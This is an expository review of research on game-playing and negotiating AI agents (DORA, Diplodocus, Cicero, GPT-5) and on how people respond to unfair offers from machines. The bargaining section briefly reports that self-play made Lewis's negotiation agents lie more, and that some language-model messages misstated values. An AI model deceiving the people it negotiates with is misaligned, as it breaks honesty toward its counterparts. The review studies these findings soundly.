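In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position needs support, and players have to form alliances, which are not binding. In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their orders.

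If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Players who finish with 17, 10 and 7 centres score 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players average 14.3 percent each.

### DORA among strangers

A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, and earlier agents narrowed the choice by learning from human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA without human games. Two neural networks learned together through self-play, one proposing promising orders and the other estimating how good a position was for each player. On each turn DORA calculated an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, played its part in it, and trained both networks on the result. It also tried small changes to its best orders and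 kept those that did better.

DORA played leading human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 100 percent in 13 games as Austria and 73 percent in 13 games as France, the harder side. DORA's results were very different with seven players. In those games, one agent played among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that plans one turn ahead with models trained on human games.

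| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 percent |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 percent |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5 percent |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2 percent |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3 percent |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2 percent |

SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply a weak player. Differences in skill may explain part of these results, but they cannot explain how the two DORA runs scored against each other. If one run had produced a better player, that player should have scored above 14.3 percent as the outsider, and neither did. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on incompatible equilibria.

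In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. If one ally supports an attack on Belgium while the other attacks Holland, the support is wasted, although either plan would have worked if both allies had expected it.

### A penalty for straying from human play

An agent can learn human conventions by copying human games, but it usually plays worse than the people it copies. Further self-play makes it stronger but less human-like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the most likely order from DORA, a self-play agent trained without human games, matched the one a person chose only 29.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for a self-play agent that started from human games. They also describe earlier work by Philip Paquette and colleagues, in which cooperation broke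 down after an agent that had learned by copying human games was trained further with reinforcement learning.

Their remedy, called piKL, subtracts a penalty from a player's score:

adjusted score = expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses each action, τ is the set that a behavioural clone predicts for people, and λ controls the size of the penalty. D is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)) over all actions a. It is zero when the player acts exactly like the clone and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely take. Against opponents whose behaviour is fixed, the best policy under this penalty is:

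π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from action a. An agent can use this formula to choose its own actions and also to predict what other players will do.

In *Diplomacy*, the method worked well for both purposes. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone against six clones. With λ at 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than planning without a penalty did, and scored slightly higher.

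The ultimatum game is a harder case for the formula. Suppose a clone predicts that people refuse an offer of $1 out of $10 nine times in ten. If the full $10 has a value of 1, accepting is worth 0.1 and refusing is worth 0.

| λ | Predicted chance that a person accepts $1 |
|---|---|
| Clone alone | 10 percent |
| 1 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 23 percent |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9 percent |

With a small λ, the refusals almost disappear from the prediction. The formula assumes that people stray from the highest score out of habit or error, and that they do so less when more is at stake. That is a sensible assumption about a clumsy military move, but a person who refuses $1 knows exactly how much they are giving up. piKL might still work with ultimatum responders, because the values of λ that suit *Diplomacy* need not suit another game. But this example shows that a designer would have to set λ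 using human refusals rather than by looking for the strongest play.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues built the penalty into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, some of which keep them close to human play. It chooses its own orders with a very low λ, so it can depart from human play when doing so raises its expected reward.

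Four agents, including two versions of Diplodocus, each played 50 games in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was.

| Agent | Average score with six people |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, trained to expect play closer to the clone | 27 percent |
| Diplodocus-Low, trained to expect a wider range of play | 26 percent |
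| BRBot, trained as a best response to the clone | 23 percent |
| DORA | 13 percent |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so DORA did about as well as an average participant. But it fell about 14 points short of Diplodocus-High, which faced similar opponents. BRBot closed much of that gap without the penalty, which suggests that having any model of people matters more than the details of piKL. The tournament was too small to establish that Diplodocus was better than BRBot, although Diplodocus also did better in a much larger set of games between agents.

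Cicero, which plays the version of Diplomacy with messages, learned from 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations. It predicts each player's orders from the board, recent moves and the conversation so far, adjusts the predictions with piKL, and then writes messages that fit its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, where its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. Nobody told the opponents they were playing with an AI, so the result shows how Cicero does when people take it for a person.

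### Did people hold grudges?

The *Diplomacy* results show that an agent can fail because its conventions differ from those of its partners, but not that people punished agents for being unfair. DORA did even worse among copies of DORA from another training run than among SearchBots, and those copies had been given no preference for fairness or revenge.

Retaliation is also hard to recognize in this game, because a player who strikes back at an attacker may be defending her position or discouraging further attacks. In the Diplodocus tournament, giving up some of her expected score to hurt the attacker would not have cost her any money, because the organizers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion.

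The most direct evidence comes from three expert players who each reviewed seven of each agent's tournament games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought DORA failed to account for human "vindictiveness over always playing best", and described a game in which DORA, as Turkey, kept playing as if Russia would not attack. Another thought DORA attacked too many players at once and did not account for them turning against it. This expert thought DORA did badly because it annoyed many players.

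These comments suggest that grudges affected some games. But they are impressions of 21 DORA games, and nobody measured how often players retaliated or how much they lost by doing so. The experts, who saw different games, also disagreed sharply about other agents. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak.

The recorded games could provide a better test. Researchers could estimate how much expected score players gave up in their first orders after being attacked. If victims gave up more to hurt the attacker than to hurt an equally threatening player who had left them alone, that would be evidence of a grudge.

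The Diplodocus agents seemed to have the opposite fault of forgetting too easily. One expert noted that Diplodocus-High often tried to ally with a player who was attacking it, and another that Diplodocus-Low appeared to reconsider its alliances every turn. Cicero modeled how its messages would affect the current turn, but not how they would affect relationships over the whole game. Its clone of human play took recent moves and conversations as input, however, so if people in the recorded games tended to retaliate, Cicero could have learned to predict retaliation without an explicit model of revenge.

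### Deal or No Deal

In bargaining, players explicitly divide something, so an unfair offer is easier to identify, at least for the researcher. A common test is Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The players have private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

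Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 to Ann and each hat 3, while the book is worth 1 to Ben and each ball 3. If Ann takes the book and the hats and Ben takes the balls, they score 10 and 9. Other splits can leave both worse off. Ben doesn't know what the hats are worth to Ann, so he can't tell whether her share is worth more than his. People seldom punish unfairness that they would have to work out, as Güth and colleagues found in their game with black and white chips, and Ben doesn't have the information to work it out.

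Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced this game in 2017, with agents that learned to negotiate in English. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes how self-play could cause those agents to drift away from language that people can interpret, even though they had started from human dialogues. To counter this drift, which is another clash of conventions, Lewis's team alternated self-play with further training on human dialogues. Self-play also made the agents lie more.

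*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) reports the bargaining experiment with 129 people described earlier, in which players could communicate only through offers. Each person played one game with each of five agents and earned money for every point. Four of the agents trained against a growing collection of earlier agents, and during play these four searched ahead and updated their estimates about the opponent. None of the five was trained on human data.

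| Agent | People's average score | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 |
| Chosen for its own earnings, first agent | 5.14 | 5.49 |
| Chosen for its own earnings, second agent | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Chosen for the highest total | 6.71 | 6.17 |
| Chosen for the least inequality | 7.39 | 5.98 |

People who played with each other averaged 6.93 points. The plain self-play agent earned the most for itself, though its lead is within the margin of error, so self-play did not stop it from doing well with people. People scored about a point less with this agent than with each other.

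The agent chosen for the least inequality averaged 1.41 points less than people did, the largest difference of any agent. The researchers had chosen it based on its play with other agents, and the equal outcomes there did not carry over to people. The first agent chosen for its own earnings used inequity aversion when it planned ahead. It had the smallest difference between the two averages, but both averages were also the lowest. Inequity aversion does not by itself help an agent find a trade that is good for both sides.

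People and agents reached a deal in 526 of 547 games, compared with 482 of 483 games between people. Games also ended after ten moves or two minutes, so a failed game was not necessarily an angry refusal. Averaged over the five agents, pairs of a person and an agent scored about 0.9 points less per player than pairs of people. The extra failures account for roughly a quarter of that difference, and the rest comes from deals that were worth less.

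### Language models that learn from their own negotiations

Liao and colleagues returned to English with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model already trained on a very large amount of human text. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers trained it further on the dialogues that scored above average. In one version each player's reward was its own points, and in another it was the sum of both players' points.

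The researchers then recruited 60 online workers, who played 1,175 games with the models and earned 20 cents a point. With the selfish reward, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when it played with copies of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played with people. These gains came almost entirely from completing more games.

| Games that ended in agreement | With copies of itself | With people |
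|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward, before self-play | 6.8 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Selfish reward, after ten rounds | 96.4 percent | 76.5 percent |
| Shared reward, before self-play | 6.8 percent | 32.7 percent |
| Shared reward, after ten rounds | 91.0 percent | 64.0 percent |

The gap between 96.4 and 76.5 percent can be explained without assuming that people turned down the agent's unfair offers, although such refusals would produce a similar gap. In the shared-reward games, neither player could gain at the other's expense, so nobody had a reason to resent a division, yet an even larger share of games with people failed.

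The game's format suggests a simpler explanation. After talking, both players privately entered the items they wanted, and the game failed unless their entries were compatible. Liao and colleagues saw people skip parts of long messages and then enter the wrong proposal. They attribute some failures to such mistakes, but note that these were partly due to the model writing messages too long to read. Some people may still have refused bad offers on purpose, but the agreement rates don't show how many.

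When the researchers excluded failed games, more rounds of self-play were no longer associated with higher scores against people. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but had apparently learned little about bargaining. Unlike Lewis's agents, it also became more honest. In the selfish version, the share of messages that misstated values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement fell from 27 to 6 percent.

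A small amount of human data was about as useful as all this self-play. A model trained on 300 successful human games scored 4.8 with people, and two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7. A third round brought no gain. In this case self-play added to what the model had learned from people instead of erasing it, perhaps because the self-play stopped so early.

### GPT-5 against business students

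In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, without training it for the task, against students finishing an MBA negotiation course. The two sides exchanged messages for up to six rounds, and each had private instructions that included the value of walking away. The researchers measured the surplus, meaning what a deal was worth to both sides beyond what they would get by walking away.

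In the first exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average, leaving the students 39.7 percent. The second exercise was a job offer with seven issues, on which students had just received coaching. GPT-5 had extra prompts that helped it track offers and plan. The students took 53.8 percent, but the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant.

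Seven of the 89 property negotiations and four of the 55 job negotiations ended without a deal. The averages give little support for blaming the seven on hard bargaining by GPT-5. The students' average share of 39.7 percent is about what human proposers offer in the ultimatum game, and responders usually accept such offers. The students also could not see how much the buyer was willing to pay, so they had no direct way to tell that they were getting the smaller share. However, the averages include only successful deals, so they would not show whether GPT-5 bargained harder in the negotiations that failed.

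GPT-5 had little selfish reason to be more generous, even if all seven failed negotiations were refusals of unfair prices. It reached a deal 92.1 percent of the time and kept 60.3 percent of the surplus in those deals, so it averaged about 56 percent overall. An even split that everyone accepted would have earned it 50 percent.

That calculation leaves out later dealings. In separate games between language models, Zhu and colleagues had another model rate how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business. Negotiators with better ratings than their opponents tended to take smaller shares. A language model's rating is a rough guide to how a person would feel, but the result suggests that a test of single deals may overstate the benefits of hard bargaining.

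### Walking away from a profitable price

One small experiment did record people walking away from deals that would have benefited them. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built an agent to sell a used car. The seller could accept no less than $12,500 and the buyer could pay no more than $13,500, so a price of $13,000 split the gain equally. The agent trained through self-play with a reward that was highest at the equal split, and a language model suggested offers that a person might make.

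Thirty people bargained with this fairness-seeking agent and with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The average price was $13,032 with the agent and $12,702 with GPT-4. The lower price gave buyers about 80 percent of the surplus.

These figures exclude conversations in which people ended the negotiation even though the price would have left them better off. Shea and Yu removed them because they considered this behaviour irrational or a misunderstanding of the instructions. All of these conversations were with GPT-4. GPT-4 was on average the more generous seller, so ungenerous offers are not the obvious explanation, but the average is weak evidence about the conversations that failed. The buyers may have thought the price unfair, hoped for a better one, or misread the task.

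When designing the agent, Shea and Yu assumed that a buyer would rather have no deal than gain less than $100, a tenth of the surplus, because earlier experiments had found that negotiators often fail to agree. The conversations they removed could have helped show whether $100 was the right threshold.

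## How people respond to unfair offers from machines

Most of the rejection rates given so far come from people who believed another person had made the offer. Experiments have variously found that people refuse offers more often, less often or equally often when they know a machine made them.

### The same offers from a person and from a computer

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey and colleagues gave 19 responders two identical sets of ten offers, one apparently from people and one from a computer. The researchers first introduced each responder to ten people who, they said, would make one offer each. The responder then lay in a brain scanner and saw either a partner's photograph or a picture of a computer before each offer. All the offers actually followed a script. Each set contained five even splits of $10, one offer of $3, two of $2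 and two of $1.

Responders accepted every even split and nearly all the $3 offers from people. The refusal rates below are calculated from the test statistics in the paper, and the last two columns show what a proposer would earn on average at those rates.

| Offer | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer | Average earnings, human proposer | Average earnings, computer proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
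| $1 | 61 percent | 34 percent | $3.55 | $5.92 |
| $2 | 47 percent | 16 percent | $4.21 | $6.74 |
| $5 | 0 percent | 0 percent | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Of these three offers, $5 would earn the most on average for a human proposer and $2 for a computer. The gap in refusals between human and computer offers is large, but each rate for the low offers comes from only 38 decisions.

Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region linked to anger and disgust, than the same offers from a computer. Responders with more activity there refused more unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues conclude that people reacted more emotionally to unfair offers from people than from a computer. That is plausible, although the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst.

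Responders still refused a third of the computer's $1 offers. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that no person would have received the larger share if the responders had accepted. A dislike of having less than other people therefore cannot explain these refusals.

### Experiments with the opposite result

Most experiments of this kind have found that people accept more unfair offers from machines than from humans, according to Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. But in their own experiment, 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 and treated AI and human proposers about the same. Treiman and colleagues showed every partner as an anonymous silhouette, whereas Sanfey and colleagues' responders had met the people who seemed to be making the offers. An unfair offer may feel more insulting when it comes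 from someone the responder has met.

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than from a person. Their game lasted 21 rounds, so some people may have refused in the hope of better offers later.

People seem willing to teach a machine to be fair. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told some participants that their choices would train an AI, and these participants refused more unfair offers than the others did. In a second experiment, people did so even when only other participants would face the AI. Refusing a $1 offer cost participants at most 5 cents in real money, but the paper reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour in this way. A model built from the choices of people who know they are training an agent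 may therefore predict too many refusals from people who are only dealing with the agent.

### When a real person receives the machine's share

Experiments also differ drastically in what happens to the money a machine earns and what participants are told, according to *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a review of more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines. In a dictator game in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, people were almost twice as willing to share with a machine when they knew a person would receive its money as when they had no information about where the money would go. People without this information tended to assume whatever suited them, much like the dictators who avoided learning what the recipient would get.

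Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, made clear that real participants received the money from decisions an early version of ChatGPT made on their behalf. In some conditions ChatGPT took over at random, and in others the participant chose whether to delegate. The people interacting with these participants made separate choices for when a human was deciding and when ChatGPT was.

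| Average choice, out of 10 | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT decides for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest offer a responder would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Offer a proposer would make | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Responders demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, by only half a percent of the amount being split. Their minimums also varied more, so some people may have become stricter and others more lenient without much change in the average. Proposers lowered their offers to ChatGPT by more than this, and in a questionnaire participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. An agent acting as responder will therefore probably get somewhat lower offers than a person would.

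When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did with a person, even though they expected others to delegate their decisions to ChatGPT.

A beneficiary can also make people more willing to accept unfair offers. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points with a person or with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. A responder who refused an offer could make a counteroffer, but by then each point was worth only 40 percent as much to her. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. The responder could not earn more by refusing 40, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to her.

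| Who made the opening offer | Acceptance of offers below half |
|---|---|
| A person | 85.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings went to nobody | 86.0 percent |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings could go to another participant | 97.6 percent |

Fu and colleagues suggest that people accepted more in the last condition because refusing could cost another participant money. But participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and had to infer that their choices could affect someone else. Some may have accepted because they thought they would receive the AI's share themselves. Each condition had only 26 participants, and offers of 40 are mild compared with the $1 and $2 offers in the 2003 experiment.

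In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues also found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person. Explaining how the algorithm worked generally made no difference.

### Norms for machines that act on someone's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate when a language model acts for someone. Participants rated each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate (−1) to very socially appropriate (1). They earned a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion.

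In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated the appropriateness of different ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. They rated an even split highest for both people and models. But they rated a model's choice lower than the same choice by a person for every gift from nothing to £7, including the even split. They seem to have objected partly to the delegation itself, not just to selfish divisions.

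In their second experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse each possible ultimatum offer. They expected participants to think that models have less right to refuse than humans do, and that humans have more right to refuse a model's offer than a human's. They expected both differences to be largest for low offers.

| Prediction | Result |
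|---|---|
| Refusing is less appropriate for a model than for a person | No significant difference |
| That difference is larger for low offers | No significant difference |
| Refusing a model's offer is more appropriate than refusing a person's | True overall, because of offers above half |
| That difference is larger for low offers | The opposite |

For offers of 0 to 4 out of 10, participants found refusing a model's offer about as appropriate as refusing a person's. For offers of 6 to 10, they found refusing a model's offer more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17. The largest difference is about a quarter of the 0.67 gap between neighbouring answers on the scale.

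Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model should not give away too much money that belongs to the person it represents. This explanation is reasonable, but their experiment measured what people consider acceptable, not whether they refuse offers. Borthakur and colleagues measured refusals and found that people were less likely to turn down an advantageous offer from an AI than from a person. An agent should not assume that people will refuse its generous offers just because they consider refusal more acceptable.

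### Intentions and recipients

The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows why it matters who receives the rest of the money. A responder might refuse $2 out of $10 from a person because she dislikes getting less than the other player. She should accept the same offer from a machine if nobody receives the other $8 and she does not count the machine's score as income. If a person receives the $8, she should still refuse.

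Fu and colleagues found that adding a human beneficiary made refusals less common, although by this logic it should have made them more common. The beneficiary in their experiment had not chosen the offer, so refusing would have punished a bystander. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT acted on behalf of the person who received the money, and responders were about as strict as they were with people.

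Responders also judge what a proposer meant by an offer, as the experiments with different alternatives showed. They may think a program cannot intend an insult, but still blame the person who told it to bargain. Dvorak and colleagues found that people's overall prosocial behaviour did not differ significantly whether the other person had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT or ChatGPT had taken over the decision at random. The choice to delegate apparently did not offend people much. But that measure combines several games, and nobody in the experiment could instruct ChatGPT to make a low offer, which might attract more blame.

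### Can machines change what people accept?

People's standards might also change as they deal with more machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) modeled this process mathematically in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*. Each simulated person offers a share p of the amount being split, accepts no less than a share q, and tends to copy people who earn more. Without machines, both p and q fall to zero.

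The artificial players try to reverse this. As proposers, they estimate each person's minimum and offer exactly that amount, so demanding more from them pays. As responders, they accept an offer of p with probability:

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ × (c − p)))

Here c is the offer they accept half the time, and θ controls how steeply acceptance rises around it. If a share g of each person's games is with machines, and people already make offers that other people just accept, a small increase in the offer pays when:

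g × ((1 − p) × f′(p) − f(p)) > (1 − g)

The left side is the net gain from games with machines, where f′(p) is the rate at which acceptance rises with the offer. The right side is the cost of giving more to people who would have accepted less.

In Cimpeanu and Stewart's main example, a tenth of games are with machines and c is 0.25, so the inequality can hold only if θ is at least about 50. At that value, machines accept an offer of 20 percent about 8 percent of the time and an offer of 30 percent about 92 percent of the time. If acceptance rises more gradually with the offer, machines cannot keep people's offers at a fairer level.

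Even with a steep curve, the population can end up in three states. People may become fairer to everyone, or continue to offer and accept almost nothing. They may also become fair to machines while refusing one another's offers. This can happen when people demand more than other people offer. Deals between people then fail, so people earn money only from machines, which reward higher demands. With the values above, people would end up offering about 32 percent and demanding half. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that the third state disappeared when machines set c at half.

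These results depend heavily on the assumption that people copy whatever earns more and have no sense of fairness. The model also leaves out reputations, and in its basic version people do not know that they are playing with machines. Demands tend to rise in the model because the machines can accurately judge the minimum each person will accept. If machines often guessed too low, people who demanded more would gain less.

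*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* gives people and machines fixed roles and finds that strict machine responders spread fairness better than generous machine proposers. A generous machine gives people no reason to become stricter, because it makes the same offer to someone who would accept anything. A strict machine rejects low offers, which gives people a reason to make fair ones. When people almost always copied higher earners, it took about 58 strict machines alongside 100 human responders to make the whole population fair. It took fewer machines when they were smarter proposers that made fair offers only to people who would insist on them, but the model assumes these machines know in advance who will insist.

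Experiments by Zhang (2024) suggest that machines could also weaken norms between people. People who received an unfair allocation from an AI were later less likely to punish a human wrongdoer than people who received one from a person. Zhang attributes this to people blaming the AI less and so having less desire to punish injustice. The mathematical models leave out this effect because their simulated people respond only to earnings.

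### Using human rejection curves for an agent

A rejection curve measured between people is often a good first estimate of how people will respond to a machine, but a designer should adjust it before using it. It seems most reliable for low, one-off offers by an agent that openly represents someone, because Dvorak and colleagues found that the lowest offer people would accept was, on average, almost the same from ChatGPT as from a person. It may also work when people are unsure whether they are dealing with a machine, since participants treated an unknown decision-maker like a person.

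The human curve may overstate refusals when nobody receives the agent's earnings or when refusing would hurt a bystander, and it may understate them when people expect to teach the agent something. Small errors often do not matter, because a selfish agent earns more by offering 4 out of 10 than by offering half as long as more than five in six people accept the lower offer. A gap as large as the one Sanfey and colleagues found would change the best offer, so the designer needs to measure refusals with the agent in its actual role and with people who know who gets the money.

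## Predictors of human play trained on experimental data

Measuring how often people refuse each new agent's offers would be slow and expensive. A model trained on thousands of recorded human choices could predict the refusals instead, and the agent could then make the offer that should earn it the most. The best-known predictors are accurate on the kinds of games they were trained on, but those games provide little information about refusals and punishment.

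### Predicting choices in matrix games

Much of this research uses matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown applied deep learning to predicting play in these games in 2016, and later predictors such as *ElementaryNet* (2025) cite their work. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Fudenberg and Liang examined games where an algorithm predicted play correctly and economists' models did not, which led them to add a parameter to the best model. On new games, they did better still with a decision tree that picked one of two economic models for each game.

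In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 generated games with two choices per player. The largest earlier meta-analysis covered one-seventeenth as many games. Each person played 20 games, with a new anonymous partner each time and no feedback, so the data show how people play a game they haven't seen before.

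Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that takes the eight payoffs in a table and returns the probability that a person chooses the first row. They adjusted the network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the share of people who chose that row. According to the preprint, they used 80 percent of the games for training, 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and 10 percent for the final test.

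They compared the network with Nash equilibrium and with behavioural theories, which allow for limited reasoning and mistakes. In these theories, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. Better options are more likely choices, but not certain ones:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (expected value of A − expected value of B)))

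The higher η is, the more reliably a player picks the better option. The next table shows one of the games in the study, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| Row player chooses B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 row player expects the column player to choose C and D equally often, so A is worth 23.5 to her and B is worth 24.5. With η at 0.1, she chooses B 52 percent of the time. A level-2 row player works out that the column player does better on average with C. If she is sure he will choose C, B is worth 34 and A is worth 17, and she chooses B 85 percent of the time.

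Zhu and colleagues score each theory by its completeness, which is its improvement over random guessing divided by the network's improvement. In the preprint, the average squared error is 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a level-1 theory with mistakes and risk aversion. That theory's improvement is therefore 0.0657, compared with 0.0802 for the network, so its completeness is 82 percent.

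| Predictor | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22 percent |
| Level-1 theory with mistakes and risk aversion | 82 percent |
| Level-2 theory that adds beliefs about the opponent's mistakes | 86 percent |
| Hybrid of theory and neural networks | 97 percent |
| Neural network alone | 100 percent by definition |

The 22 percent figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts human play. Its average squared error was 0.1625, nearly twice that of guessing, so the researchers scored it only on R², which measures how well predictions track the differences between games. Equilibrium often predicts that everyone will make the same choice, which rarely happens.

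Even with a score of 100 percent, the network has a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points. Some of that error is noise in the data, because only about 39 people played each game from each side.

The hybrid keeps the formula above but uses neural networks to set the depth of reasoning and the rate of mistakes for each game. On 500 new games with about 1,000 new people, it reached an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.26 for Nash equilibrium. The researchers generated the new games in the same way as the old ones, so this shows that the hybrid can predict play when the payoffs are new, but not whether it can do so in new kinds of games.

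### When fairness looks like a mistake

The behavioural theories and the hybrid count only a player's own payoffs, so they treat any sacrifice for fairness as a mistake. In the game above, a player who expects C can take 34 and leave the other player 2, or choose A, which gives her 17 and the other player 20. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, someone with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.6 values the first outcome at 14.8 and the second at 15.5, so she prefers A even though it earns her 17 points less. The plain network can learn to predict her choice because it also receives the other player's payoffs.

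Zhu and colleagues found that the feature of a game most strongly associated with mistakes was how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. They regard this inequality as a source of complexity, since it may be harder to take the perspective of someone in a very different position. People did take longer and feel less certain in games that scored as more complex on the researchers' index, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.24. Generosity by players who stood to earn more would also look like extra mistakes, so some of the estimated mistakes may be deliberate choices. The recorded choices could help separate the two explanations, because generous players would mostly depart from the theory in ways that helped their opponents, and confused players would not.

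### Centaur

Matrix games are a narrow sample of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover much more of it with a single model, Centaur. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into plain text and further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on this collection, Psych-101. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, and they trained the model to predict only the person's choices, not the instructions or feedback.

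Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur gave these participants' actual choices a typical probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for specialized psychological models. It also predicted choices better than both in an experiment with an unfamiliar cover story and in one with an extra option. It predicted choices in logical reasoning tasks better than Llama did, even though its training data included no such tasks.

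One test of Centaur used an earlier experiment in which people tried to predict either human players or an artificial player in four standard economic games. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player 35 percent of the time, much as people had.

Centaur's advantage over specialized models depends partly on having the person's earlier choices as input. In the preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had Centaur predict each choice without the earlier part of the session. On the two datasets they tried, one about risky gambles and one about waiting for money, it did only about as well as the specialized models. An agent making a single offer to a stranger also has no earlier choices to go on.

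### Doubts about Centaur

A model can predict a person's next choice well without being able to produce humanlike behaviour by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people rarely switch, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

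When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this task, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted the recorded choices less well but adapted more. These choices came from a simulated learner, not people, which limits the comparison. But Centaur also failed to reproduce a well-known human pattern in a second task, for which the researchers had human data. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in that task, using different measures.

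An agent that plans several rounds ahead needs a model that can do both. To decide whether to make a low offer now, it has to simulate the refusal, its own next offer and the reply to that offer, basing each prediction on the choices already simulated.

Other critics doubt that Centaur responds to the task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that its accuracy may come from how the researchers built the dataset. Burr, a commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, replies that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, and that Centaur still did best when it had the full context. He nonetheless thinks they have shifted the burden of proof. The criticism matters for fairness because the ultimatum and dictator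 games differ by a single rule, and a model that missed it would make the same forecast for both.

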